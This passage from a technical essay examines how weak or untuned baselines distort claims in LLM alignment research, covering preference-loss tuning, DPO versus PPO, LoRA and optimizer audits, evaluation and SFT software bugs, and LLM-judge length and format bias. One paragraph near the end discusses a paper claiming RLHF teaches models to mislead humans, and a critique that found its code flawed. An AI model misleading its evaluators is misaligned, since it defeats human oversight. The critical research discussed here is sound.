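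For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues did SFT on about 208,000 conversations and preference training on about 61,000 pairs. They planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. Compared with leaving β at 1, tuning it raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. A paper that used ASFT as a baseline without tuning β could therefore have beaten it with a loss that was no better.

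The next table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The number of combinations comes from the search ranges in the paper's appendix.

| Loss | Type | Combinations | Best β | Best score | Mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 28.25% | 25.67% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 28.18% | 27.07% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 1.0 | 27.65% | 26.99% |
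| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 26.82% | 26.16% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 0.0003 | 23.21% | 22.51% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 0.0003 | 23.19% | 22.75% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 0.003 | 23.15% | 22.52% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 0.1 | 20.82% | 20.26% |

The best values of β differ by a factor of more than 3,000 because the methods compute r on different scales. Giving every method the same β would therefore be unfair, since most of them would perform far worse than at their best β.

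No pairwise loss is clearly the best. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and ORPO ranks first among the pairwise losses by best run but last by the mean of the top three runs. However, the pairwise losses score 5.1 points higher on average than the pointwise losses, and each of the four pairwise losses scores higher than all four pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, only this one gives a difference this large in that direction.

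Selection noise is unlikely to account for this. Gorbatovski and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 scores both to choose settings and to report results, so every best score is somewhat inflated. But even a search over 24 equally good settings would add only about 1.6 points, and would do so in both groups. Where tuning was unequal, it favoured the losing group, since DPO, IPO and SimPO had the fewest combinations of settings. This was partly because the team had already seen DPO and IPO get worse at low learning rates.

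A cleaner test changed only the form of the loss, using AlphaPO, a newer way of computing r, in both a pairwise and a pointwise version. On mathematics problems scored against an answer key rather than by a judge, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is that adding the same amount to r(w) and r(l) changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to fit the general level of the scores for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking. The difference also depends on the model and task. With a 3-billion-parameter model it shrank to half a point on AlpacaEval 2, and on summarization seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons.

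These results make some published rankings hard to interpret. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) ranked KTO first among four methods on nearly all its tests after SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the study kept β fixed, but they didn't test KTO, so its lead may be real. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) introduces a loss that beats SimPO by 0.66 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-adjusted win rate. If the noise is again about 0.8 points, the best of three equally good runs would typically beat their average by about 0.66 points. The new loss's 2.6-point lead on Arena-Hard is better evidence of an improvement.

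### DPO against PPO

Before DPO, developers usually trained on human preferences with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model. Which of the two performs better depends heavily on how carefully researchers tuned each one.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons of PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed better after careful tuning, while Ivison and colleagues found that DPO could match it with high-quality preference data. In the second study, better data improved results by 8%, and replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%.

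PPO and DPO also fail in different ways. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes PPO as sensitive to its settings and DPO as likely to overfit noisy data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also reports that DPO depends more on data quality. PPO with default settings is therefore a weak baseline, and so is DPO trained on noisy preferences, even with a carefully tuned β.

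DPO and PPO score similarly in recent results on small models. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO averaged 4.70, 6.45 and 7.39 on three models over eight kinds of task, and PPO averaged 4.94, 6.23 and 7.37. ORPO's results show why such tables shouldn't be read too literally. It scored 2.12 on Llama 3.2 3B, where the base model scored 6.33, but did about as well as DPO on SmolLM-3B. A collapse on one model looks more like a failed run or an unsuitable setting than a defect of the loss. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, tuned ORPO came within a point of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B.

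The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the methods. PPO seems able to win by a modest margin when somebody tunes it well and can afford the training, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts at four to eight times the cost of the alternatives. DPO is competitive when the preference data are clean and varied. The same source states that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO, but with equal tuning the difference on the 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.8 points.

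### Low-rank fine-tuning and optimizers

Papers other than AxBench have also tuned LoRA poorly. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on variants of LoRA's small add-on that researchers say work better. Of these, 46 kept the learning rate fixed, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and size of the add-on together.

They then ran plain LoRA and nine variants of it on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, with a wide hyperparameter search for each. The tasks included instruction following, mathematics, code and common sense. Once every method had a suitable learning rate, their best scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. In one set of mathematics experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other. The original papers had reported much larger gains, such as 37.2% for a variant called DoRA.

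The variants did differ in the learning rate they needed. PiSSA, which starts the add-on from the main components of the original weights, worked best at about a tenth of LoRA's rate. Theory suggests a reason:

best learning rate ∝ 1/λ

where λ measures how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction. Large steps overshoot in a narrow valley. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA and two similar variants begin training where λ is much larger than for plain LoRA.

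*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how unequal tuning can produce a false gain. On the GLUE language-understanding tasks, plain LoRA averaged 55.23 at the lowest learning rate and 79.66 at a higher one. Variants that change the starting point did better at low rates because they enlarge the updates. Anyone who tested only a low rate would have credited those variants with an improvement that plain LoRA gets from a larger learning rate. Only RaSA, at 81.37, clearly beat LoRA's best score.

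An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Inventors of new optimizers have often reported training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that several of these comparisons used an AdamW recipe with a poor learning rate. Changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

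Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers by adjusting one setting at a time until nothing improved. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. As with the preference losses, one real difference remained, between optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, such as Muon, and those that treat each weight separately. On models below 520 million parameters, the matrix optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while the others were much closer to it.

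The study also found that Lion, another optimizer, needs a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training. Copying the baseline's settings can therefore harm the new method, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) also warns. These experiments concern pretraining, so they provide little evidence about which optimizer suits alignment, but an alignment researcher who copies settings from another method runs the same risk.

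### Older audits

Melis and colleagues reported similar findings years ago in the audit that Lipton and Steinhardt describe, which examined two published improvements on the LSTM, an older network design for language modelling.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied systems that predict how people will rate films. Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 on a standard data set for Bayesian matrix factorization, an old method. Careful set-up reduced its error to 0.7633, just below the 0.7634 of the best new method from five years of research. Adding ideas about a decade old reduced it further to 0.7485.

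Tests of statistical significance had not caught the problem. One paper gave the old method's error with a standard deviation of 0.0004, but the better set-up changed the result by 0.056. The standard deviation measured only how much the result varied within one set-up, not whether that set-up was any good. Rendle and colleagues add that a grid search may not help either, because it can leave out choices an expert makes without thinking, such as shuffling the training data.

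In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of a loss function from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automatic search and found that newer losses were hardly more accurate than older ones. In one test on photographs of birds, the 2006 loss found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, more often than any newer loss. On cars it scored 81.8% and the best newer loss scored 85.5%, so there had been some progress. Musgrave and colleagues trace many of the low baseline scores to a flawed 2016 implementation that later papers kept citing. They also found that most papers had tuned their methods on the test set.

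The clearest sign of unequal effort comes from image classification with few training examples. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) tuned a standard classifier and eight specialised methods, and the standard classifier beat seven of the eight on average. They also compared their results with the published ones.

| Specialised method | Its baseline, as published | The same baseline, retuned | Change in the specialised method |
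|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 46.5% | 58.2% | −0.5 points |
| Harmonic Networks | 52.2% | 58.2% | −2 points |
| Full Convolution | 26.4% | 45.0% | +5 points |

The training images were not exactly the same, so the changes are approximate. Even so, tuning helped the baselines far more than the specialised methods, which suggests that the inventors had already tuned their own methods well.

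Readers often can't tell from a paper whether the baselines were tuned as carefully as the proposed method. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) reviewed 56 papers on finding faults in software. Of these, 73% discussed tuning the proposed model, but 78% gave no information about tuning the baselines and 94% didn't report the ranges of settings searched for them. None gave the baselines' best settings. Mukhtar and colleagues caution that some teams may have tuned their baselines without saying so.

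### What counts as equal effort

Researchers can equalise the number of trials, the computation spent on them or the time experts put in, and each choice favours different methods.

An equal number of tuning trials is easy to check. Brigato and colleagues gave every method 100 or 250 trials, depending on the data set. But the same number of trials covers less of the search space when a method has more settings. With four values per setting, 16 trials cover every combination of two settings but only a sixteenth of the combinations of four. This is partly fair, since a method that is hard to tune in an experiment will also be hard for its users to tune. The experimenter should choose ranges that suit each method and extend them if the best value lies at an edge.

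Equal compute favours methods that use less compute per run. If a PPO run uses four to eight times as much compute as a DPO run, the compute for eight PPO runs is enough for 32 to 64 DPO runs. By the arithmetic above, luck alone then gives DPO an extra 0.6σ to 0.9σ before any fresh test. A company with a fixed budget would face the same trade-off, so equal compute suits package questions. Equal trials are usually more informative for a component question, such as whether one loss is better than another.

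Expert time is the hardest part of tuning to equalise. For *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), Anand, Wang and colleagues asked 31 people to tune the same image classifier for up to two hours, with identical hardware and random seeds. Final accuracy rose with experience (a rank correlation of 0.60), but experienced people's results still differed by up to 5 points. A method's inventors have usually worked with it for months, so tuning the baseline for the same number of hours doesn't make up for their extra expertise.

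Competitions can partly equalize tuning effort. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, participants gained by improving any method, old or new. Rendle and colleagues show that the error of plain matrix factorization fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on the same test as different teams worked on it, a large improvement for that contest. Alignment has few benchmarks where people get credit for improving an old baseline, but a research team can at least start from the best published settings or ask the baseline's developers to check the team's settings.

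Tuning well can take a lot of compute. A single run in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so testing 24 combinations of settings took 24 to 48 GPU-days, and the whole project used about 651. A team without that much compute can test fewer methods or search on a smaller model, though the best settings may change with model size.

Whatever the budget, publishing every trial is more useful than publishing only the best one, because readers can then calculate the expected result of a search with fewer trials. To do this, they rank the trials by their scores on the tuning questions and average the corresponding test scores using the best-of-N formula in "Matching compute". If the new method leads after five trials but not after 30, it is easier to tune, which is a real advantage but a different one from scoring higher after a longer search.

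### Settings of the inference procedure

Methods that leave the weights unchanged also have settings to tune. A revision procedure needs a maximum number of rounds and a rule for when to revise, and best-of-N needs a number of samples and a temperature. The wording of the prompts needs its own search (see "Matching the information in the prompt").

Reflect-Reasoning shows why these settings matter. Its reinforcement learning rewarded revision, so training in effect tuned how often the model revised. Nobody tuned this for the prompted baseline, which often kept its drafts unchanged. Bell and colleagues could have tuned the baseline's revision rule on the 125 training principles, keeping the test principles unseen.

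The bank can do this with its old model by having it grade each draft from 1 to 10 for compliance with the twelve rules and revise any draft that scores below a threshold. These invented figures show the percentage of final answers that comply.

| Revise drafts graded | At most one round | At most two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 73% | 74% |
| Below 8 | 79% | 81% |
| Always | 80% | 78% |

The supplier's model, which revises its drafts, scored 82%. It leads a baseline with a threshold of 5 and one round by 9 points, but leads the best baseline setting by only 1. The bank has to measure that smaller lead on new questions because it picked the best of six scores. The second round also requires extra calls, which a compute-matched comparison would count.

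This search needs only one set of generations. For each question, the bank has the model write a draft and then revise it twice, and it records the grade of each version before the next revision. For any threshold and limit, the final answer is the first version that reaches the threshold or, if none does, the last one the limit allows. The bank can then compute all six results from the same saved text, counting only the calls each setting would have made. Changing the prompt or temperature would require new generations, but still no training.

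## Baselines weakened by faulty code and evaluation settings

A baseline with good settings can still score too low if the evaluation program parses its answers incorrectly or the software that trained it contains an error. Such faults are usually accidental and hard to notice, since the program still runs and prints a plausible score. The two best-documented cases come from mathematical reasoning. In 2025, several research teams reported scores that were too low for the models they started from, and an error in popular training software weakened SFT baselines for more than a year.

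### Starting models that scored too low

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key and rewards a match. During 2025, some teams reported large gains with hardly any such guidance. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained on a single problem, and *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) gave rewards at random. Both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, which means it had only been pretrained. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 28 points after training on one problem and by 21 after training on random rewards.

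In an essay published the same year, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind. In most of them, the starting model scored well below the figures from its developer or standardized evaluations. For example, Shao and colleagues reported 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu also worked on, reported 64.3%.

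Chandak and colleagues inferred several possible causes from the papers' descriptions of their evaluations: an unsuitable prompt format, a program that failed to find correct answers, a poor choice of temperature, and an output limit that stopped the model before it finished.

Faulty code or evaluation settings can make training seem to improve a model's reasoning when it improves only the format of its answers. Suppose a model solves 64 of 100 problems but puts only 49 of the correct answers where the grading program checks for them. Reinforcement learning rewards only the correct answers the program can read, so the model soon learns to put them in the right place. Its score rises by 15 points, although it solves no more problems.

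To show how much the starting score matters, the next table lists Shao and colleagues' results minus each of the two measurements of the untrained model.

| What training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Correct answers to one problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Particular wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
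| Nothing (random rewards) | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the right format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

### The objection to re-measuring one side

The last column isn't a fair comparison either, as a reader objected after the essay appeared. It uses the better set-up for the untrained model and the original set-up for the trained ones. The effect of training under the better set-up is

S(trained, better set-up) − S(untrained, better set-up)

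and the essay supplies only the second of these scores. If the better set-up added 15 points to every model, the trained models would improve too and the original gains would stand.

Chandak and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, the teams had not released the trained weights, so nobody outside the teams could measure the missing score. They said their main point was the narrower one that a higher score after training is not evidence of better reasoning if a change of inference settings can raise the score. In the essay they concede that it is not fully fair to compare a developer's score obtained with worked examples in the prompt to a trained model's score obtained without them, but they argue that training should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. Their analysis therefore shows that the papers' evidence was too weak to support their conclusions, but not that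 the conclusions were false.

Hochlehnert and colleagues had used the better set-up to test both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three other models that different teams trained from it. The trained models scored 76.5% to 79.4% on MATH-500, between 12 and 15 points above the untrained model. Shao and colleagues' best model reached 78.5% under the original set-up, so if the better set-up added 15 points to every model, we would expect trained models to score about 93%. The better set-up seems to help the untrained model far more than trained ones. About half of the original 29-point gain from correct rewards probably survives, but this doesn't settle how much of the gain from random rewards does.

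### Evidence from the criticised papers

Wang and colleagues had looked into the format explanation themselves. They tracked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while it trained on one problem. For evaluation, they prompted the model to put its final answer in a box, using a formatting command. They also used an LLM judge to check whether each response contained a correct answer, boxed or not.

| Training step | Responses with a box | Correct, by program | Correct, by judge |
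|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

Almost 34 of the 38 points came in the first 60 steps, as nearly all responses came to include a box. But the judge found hardly any correct answers outside the box in the untrained model's responses, so boxing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Wang and colleagues report that about 40% of this model's responses ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching a final answer. Much of what the model learned was probably to finish its responses, which is useful but isn't an improvement in mathematical ability.

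In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, and the score rose from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers to the same problem raised it from 36.0% to 72.8%, so the reward that ignored correctness produced 80% of the gain.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models without training, by putting the training problem and a solution the model had written in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 75.4%, compared with 51.0% without the example and 79.2% after training on it, so training added only 3.8 points over prompting with the example. Even that gain may be overstated, because they chose the version of the trained model with the best average on the test benchmarks. But the smaller model reached only 59.0% with the example in its prompt, compared with 72.8% after training. The choice of example also mattered, since four standard examples from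 Qwen's evaluation code raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score only to 59.2%.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, states that the team's findings hold across several prompts. It also reports that prompting the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with meaningless filler text raised its score by 19.4 points. That would put it at about 69%, within 2 points of the model trained on random rewards. The post links to the team's code and models, so other researchers can test trained and untrained models under the same conditions.

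The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at ICML 2026 still reports the 21.4-point gain and offers an explanation. The training algorithm clips each update to limit how far a token's probability can move, and this clipping can amplify behaviors the model already has. Before training, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code, without running it, in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random or deliberately wrong rewards, it wrote code in about 90% of its answers or more.

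This can't be the whole explanation. If the model had written code in every answer and been right 60.9% of the time, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the reported gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival accounts and concludes that the question is still open. One is that Qwen had seen the test, which would explain why it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. The other is that strong models in general can benefit from random rewards.

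### Unreadable answers and unfinished answers

Two studies from October 2026 separate these problems by treating trained and untrained models alike. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated answers from released models before and after reinforcement learning and scored the same text twice, once with programs from public evaluation code, several of which look first for a boxed answer, and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere. The difference between the gains under the two methods is the part of the gain due to the answer's position.

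Lyu's main results cover four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The public programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points and the more flexible program measured 4.0, so 82% of the apparent gain came from formatting. When independent language models read a sample of the responses, the figure was 77%. But on MATH-500 and GSM8K, almost every readable answer was already in a box before and after training. This is consistent with the results from Wang and colleagues' judge, and suggests that misplaced answers weren't the main reason for Qwen's low MATH-500 scores.

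The effect also depends on the model. Format explained almost none of the gain for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests that the programs' developers don't use them for, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to any published result.

Output limits can matter as much as parsing. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from, on mathematics and physics. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from how often the model finished within the limit. Yang then selected problems where the trained model had finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. On these problems, the starting model scored 44% and the trained model 68% at that limit, but the starting model reached 80% when allowed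 64,000 tokens.

Some of the improvement was real. Sixteen of the trained models started from models that already finished at least 93% of their physics solutions within the length limit used for training. At that limit, all 16 were right more often than their starting models when they finished, which added about 3 points on average. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the training limit, because a lower limit favors the model that writes less.

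### Every model under one set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated a wide range of published models with the same software and hardware. For each model, they tuned sampling settings such as temperature and used the appropriate prompt format. They ran the small benchmarks ten times and the larger ones three times.

Their preliminary tests explain why published scores disagree so much. Changing only the random seed moved scores on the 30-question 2024 AIME by up to 15 points, and so did changing the temperature. Running the same model on different computers moved scores by up to 8 points. One model scored 26.6% with both of two evaluation programs, but another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other.

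Under the common set-up, most reinforcement learning methods produced no significant gain on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS, for example, did not replicate. DeepScaleR was the exception, raising the model's score from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

Base models improved much more, as these MATH-500 scores show. The last column gives the version that Qwen itself trained to follow instructions.

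| Base model | Untrained | After reinforcement learning | Qwen's instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 76.5% to 79.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 77.9% to 83.9% | 77.1% |

The gains of 12 to 22 points from reinforcement learning are too large to call modest, as the abstract does. However, the study shows that some gains were specific to familiar tests. LIMR, one of the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10 points on the 2024 AIME and none on the 2025 AIME. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, gained about 16 points on both.

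Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT generalizes better than reinforcement learning. However, their SFT models learned from reasoning written by larger models, while the reinforcement-learning models trained from base models did not. Because the training data differed as well as the algorithm, the comparison gives little evidence about the algorithms themselves.

### When the surprising results hold

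In *Mirage or Method?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether weak rewards and tiny training sets work outside Qwen models and mathematics. They predicted that these methods would work only on tasks where the model was already capable, which they measured by how often at least one of several attempts was correct. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B was strong in mathematics and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was weak. Both models were strong on "Operation" puzzles, which define a new arithmetic symbol and ask for a calculation with it, and weak on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

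| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 60.4% |
| Correct rewards | 71.0% | 82.4% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 76.0% |
| Random rewards | 57.5% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| Format rewards | 55.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 31.5% | 68.8% |
| One selected problem | 65.2% | 69.2% | 0.8% | 30.3% | 69.2% |

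Correct rewards helped everywhere. Random rewards and single-problem training helped mainly where the model was already strong, although random rewards also raised Qwen's SynLogic score by almost 9 points. Neither model could complete the Operation puzzles from a partial question, so having seen the test can't explain the gains there, which counts against contamination as the only cause.

The study has the same weakness as the papers it examines. Its starting score for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is 40.8%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Three of the four weaker kinds of training in the table or its MATH-500 comparison would be hard to call improvements over 64.6%: random rewards reached 57.5%, format rewards 55.3% and deliberately wrong rewards 57.0%. The cause of the gap between the two starting scores is unclear, because the studies report closely matching scores for the same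 model on two other mathematics tests.

The Operation results for Qwen are therefore the better evidence about random rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26 points, while format rewards raised it by 10, so they did more there than teach a format. For Llama, the two rewards had almost the same effect. A researcher who proposes a weaker training signal should follow Shao and colleagues' advice and test it on several model families, with a format-reward baseline for each.

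### Two errors in SFT software

In the papers above, the evaluation made untrained models look weaker than they were. Errors in training software can also make the baseline itself weak. Many developers train reasoning models in two stages, first with SFT on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Several papers reported that newer "mixed-policy" methods, which blend the two, work better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two software errors had lowered the SFT baselines in these comparisons.

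The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A training batch is often too big for a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, computes the weight changes from each, adds them up and updates the model once. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can run the update on the computer's main processor. From September 2024, updates in this mode used only the first micro-batch's contribution. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect on the update, and the software gave no warning.

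The other error was in how OpenRLHF, a training program built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss. SFT should give every token of the example answers equal weight, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each small group of examples and then averaged the results. If one group has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1. OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5, because each token in the first group counts nine times as much as one in the second.

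Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each error fixed in turn. They also trained it with verl, a separate program that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over six benchmarks and three training runs.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

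The DeepSpeed error accounts for most of the 5.7 points. It didn't affect the mixed-policy methods, which were built in verl, so it weakened only the baselines. The averaging error was less one-sided, since early versions of verl had it too.

The SFT baseline in SRFT, a mixed-policy method, was weak for a different reason. Its learning rate was one-tenth of the one used elsewhere (see "Equal effort in tuning"). Better settings cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

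### The corrected comparison

The next table compares the repaired baselines with the published results of the rival methods. Its mathematics average for Qwen uses slightly different benchmarks from those in the repair table, so the SFT score differs between the two tables.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
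| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |

SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats the best published competing method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. The gap is larger on Llama, probably because Llama saw less mathematics in pretraining. A mixed-policy method has to teach the model the basics while the model's own attempts almost never earn a reward, whereas after SFT about 60% of the model's attempts are already correct when reinforcement learning starts.

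The two-stage recipe's lead on Qwen is less certain, because Limozin and colleagues reran two rival methods but took SRFT's score from its paper. One of the two, LUFFY, scored 46.3 in their rerun and 50.1 in its own paper, so results from different laboratories can differ by as much as the recipe's lead over SRFT. The recipe would still comfortably beat LUFFY's published score.

SRFT keeps its lead outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. Three-quarters of that gap comes from GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so the difference could be noise. The SFT model's score on this test is also oddly low at 24.6%, no better than guessing among four options, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. Unreadable or unfinished answers could produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't examine this.

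Limozin and colleagues also tested a version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500. It averaged 55.6 in mathematics, higher than every mixed-policy method, and used about 55% of LUFFY's training compute and 41% of that of ReLIFT, the other method they reran.

They acknowledge that mixed-policy training might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, a setup nobody had tested. They also couldn't confirm that the ReLIFT and HPT teams' baselines contained the errors, because neither team had published its full SFT configuration.

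### Checks that would have caught these errors

The easiest check is to reproduce a known score before training anything. A team that measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49% and found other evaluations near 64% would have had reason to check its prompt and output limit. The known score has to come from the same questions with the same number of worked examples. A mismatch would not necessarily reveal its cause, since Shao and colleagues had used Qwen's own system prompt. For the many alignment tests without official scores, a team can run a public model that someone else has already evaluated on the same test.

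That check wouldn't have exposed the DeepSpeed error, because the error damaged only the fine-tuned baseline, not the original model. A second implementation did expose it. Testing a single update takes much less compute than training a model twice. A batch should change the weights by the same amount, apart from rounding, whether the software processes it whole or in eight parts. With either error, the two results would usually differ. Limozin and colleagues also found that the DeepSpeed error made the recorded updates conspicuously small, which a few training steps in both programs would have shown.

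Released outputs let others rescore the answers without running a model, as Lyu did with stored text. Released weights let them change the prompt or output limit for both models, which the debate over the seven papers lacked. Neither outputs nor weights would reliably reveal a training error, so researchers also need to publish the baseline's training code and configuration.

Alignment research is exposed to most of these faults because SFT is a standard baseline and teams use the same training libraries. An LLM judge doesn't need a boxed answer, but in critique and revision a program usually has to separate the final answer from the draft and the criticism. If an untrained baseline leaves out a heading, the program may send the judge the wrong part. A model trained on those headings will seldom leave one out, so the experimenter should report how often extraction fails for each system.

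Code errors have cast doubt on one prominent alignment result, though they did not involve a weak baseline. A paper at ICLR 2025 reported that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed that paper's code and found major errors that made the training set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. The other experiments would need the same correction to establish whether the effect exists.

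## Scoring answers that differ in length and form

A judge can treat two systems unequally even when they have equal information, compute and tuning. Revised answers are often longer than direct ones, and they may have more headings, name the principles they follow or include the critique used to revise them. If the judge rewards these features for their own sake, a revision method gets credit for how its answers look.

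### Length and layout

One way to measure such a preference is to show a judge two answers with the same content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no substance. Other pairs differed only in layout, with one answer in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullets and bold type. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

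| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people who judged 30 of the layout pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate, but the gap between the two people and most of these judges is clear.

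*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models from the table. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, so this correlation can't isolate the effect of padding. The study also used only one set of judging instructions. The safest course is to test the judge on the experiment's own material, for example by padding 50 of the baseline's answers and counting how often the judge prefers the padded versions.

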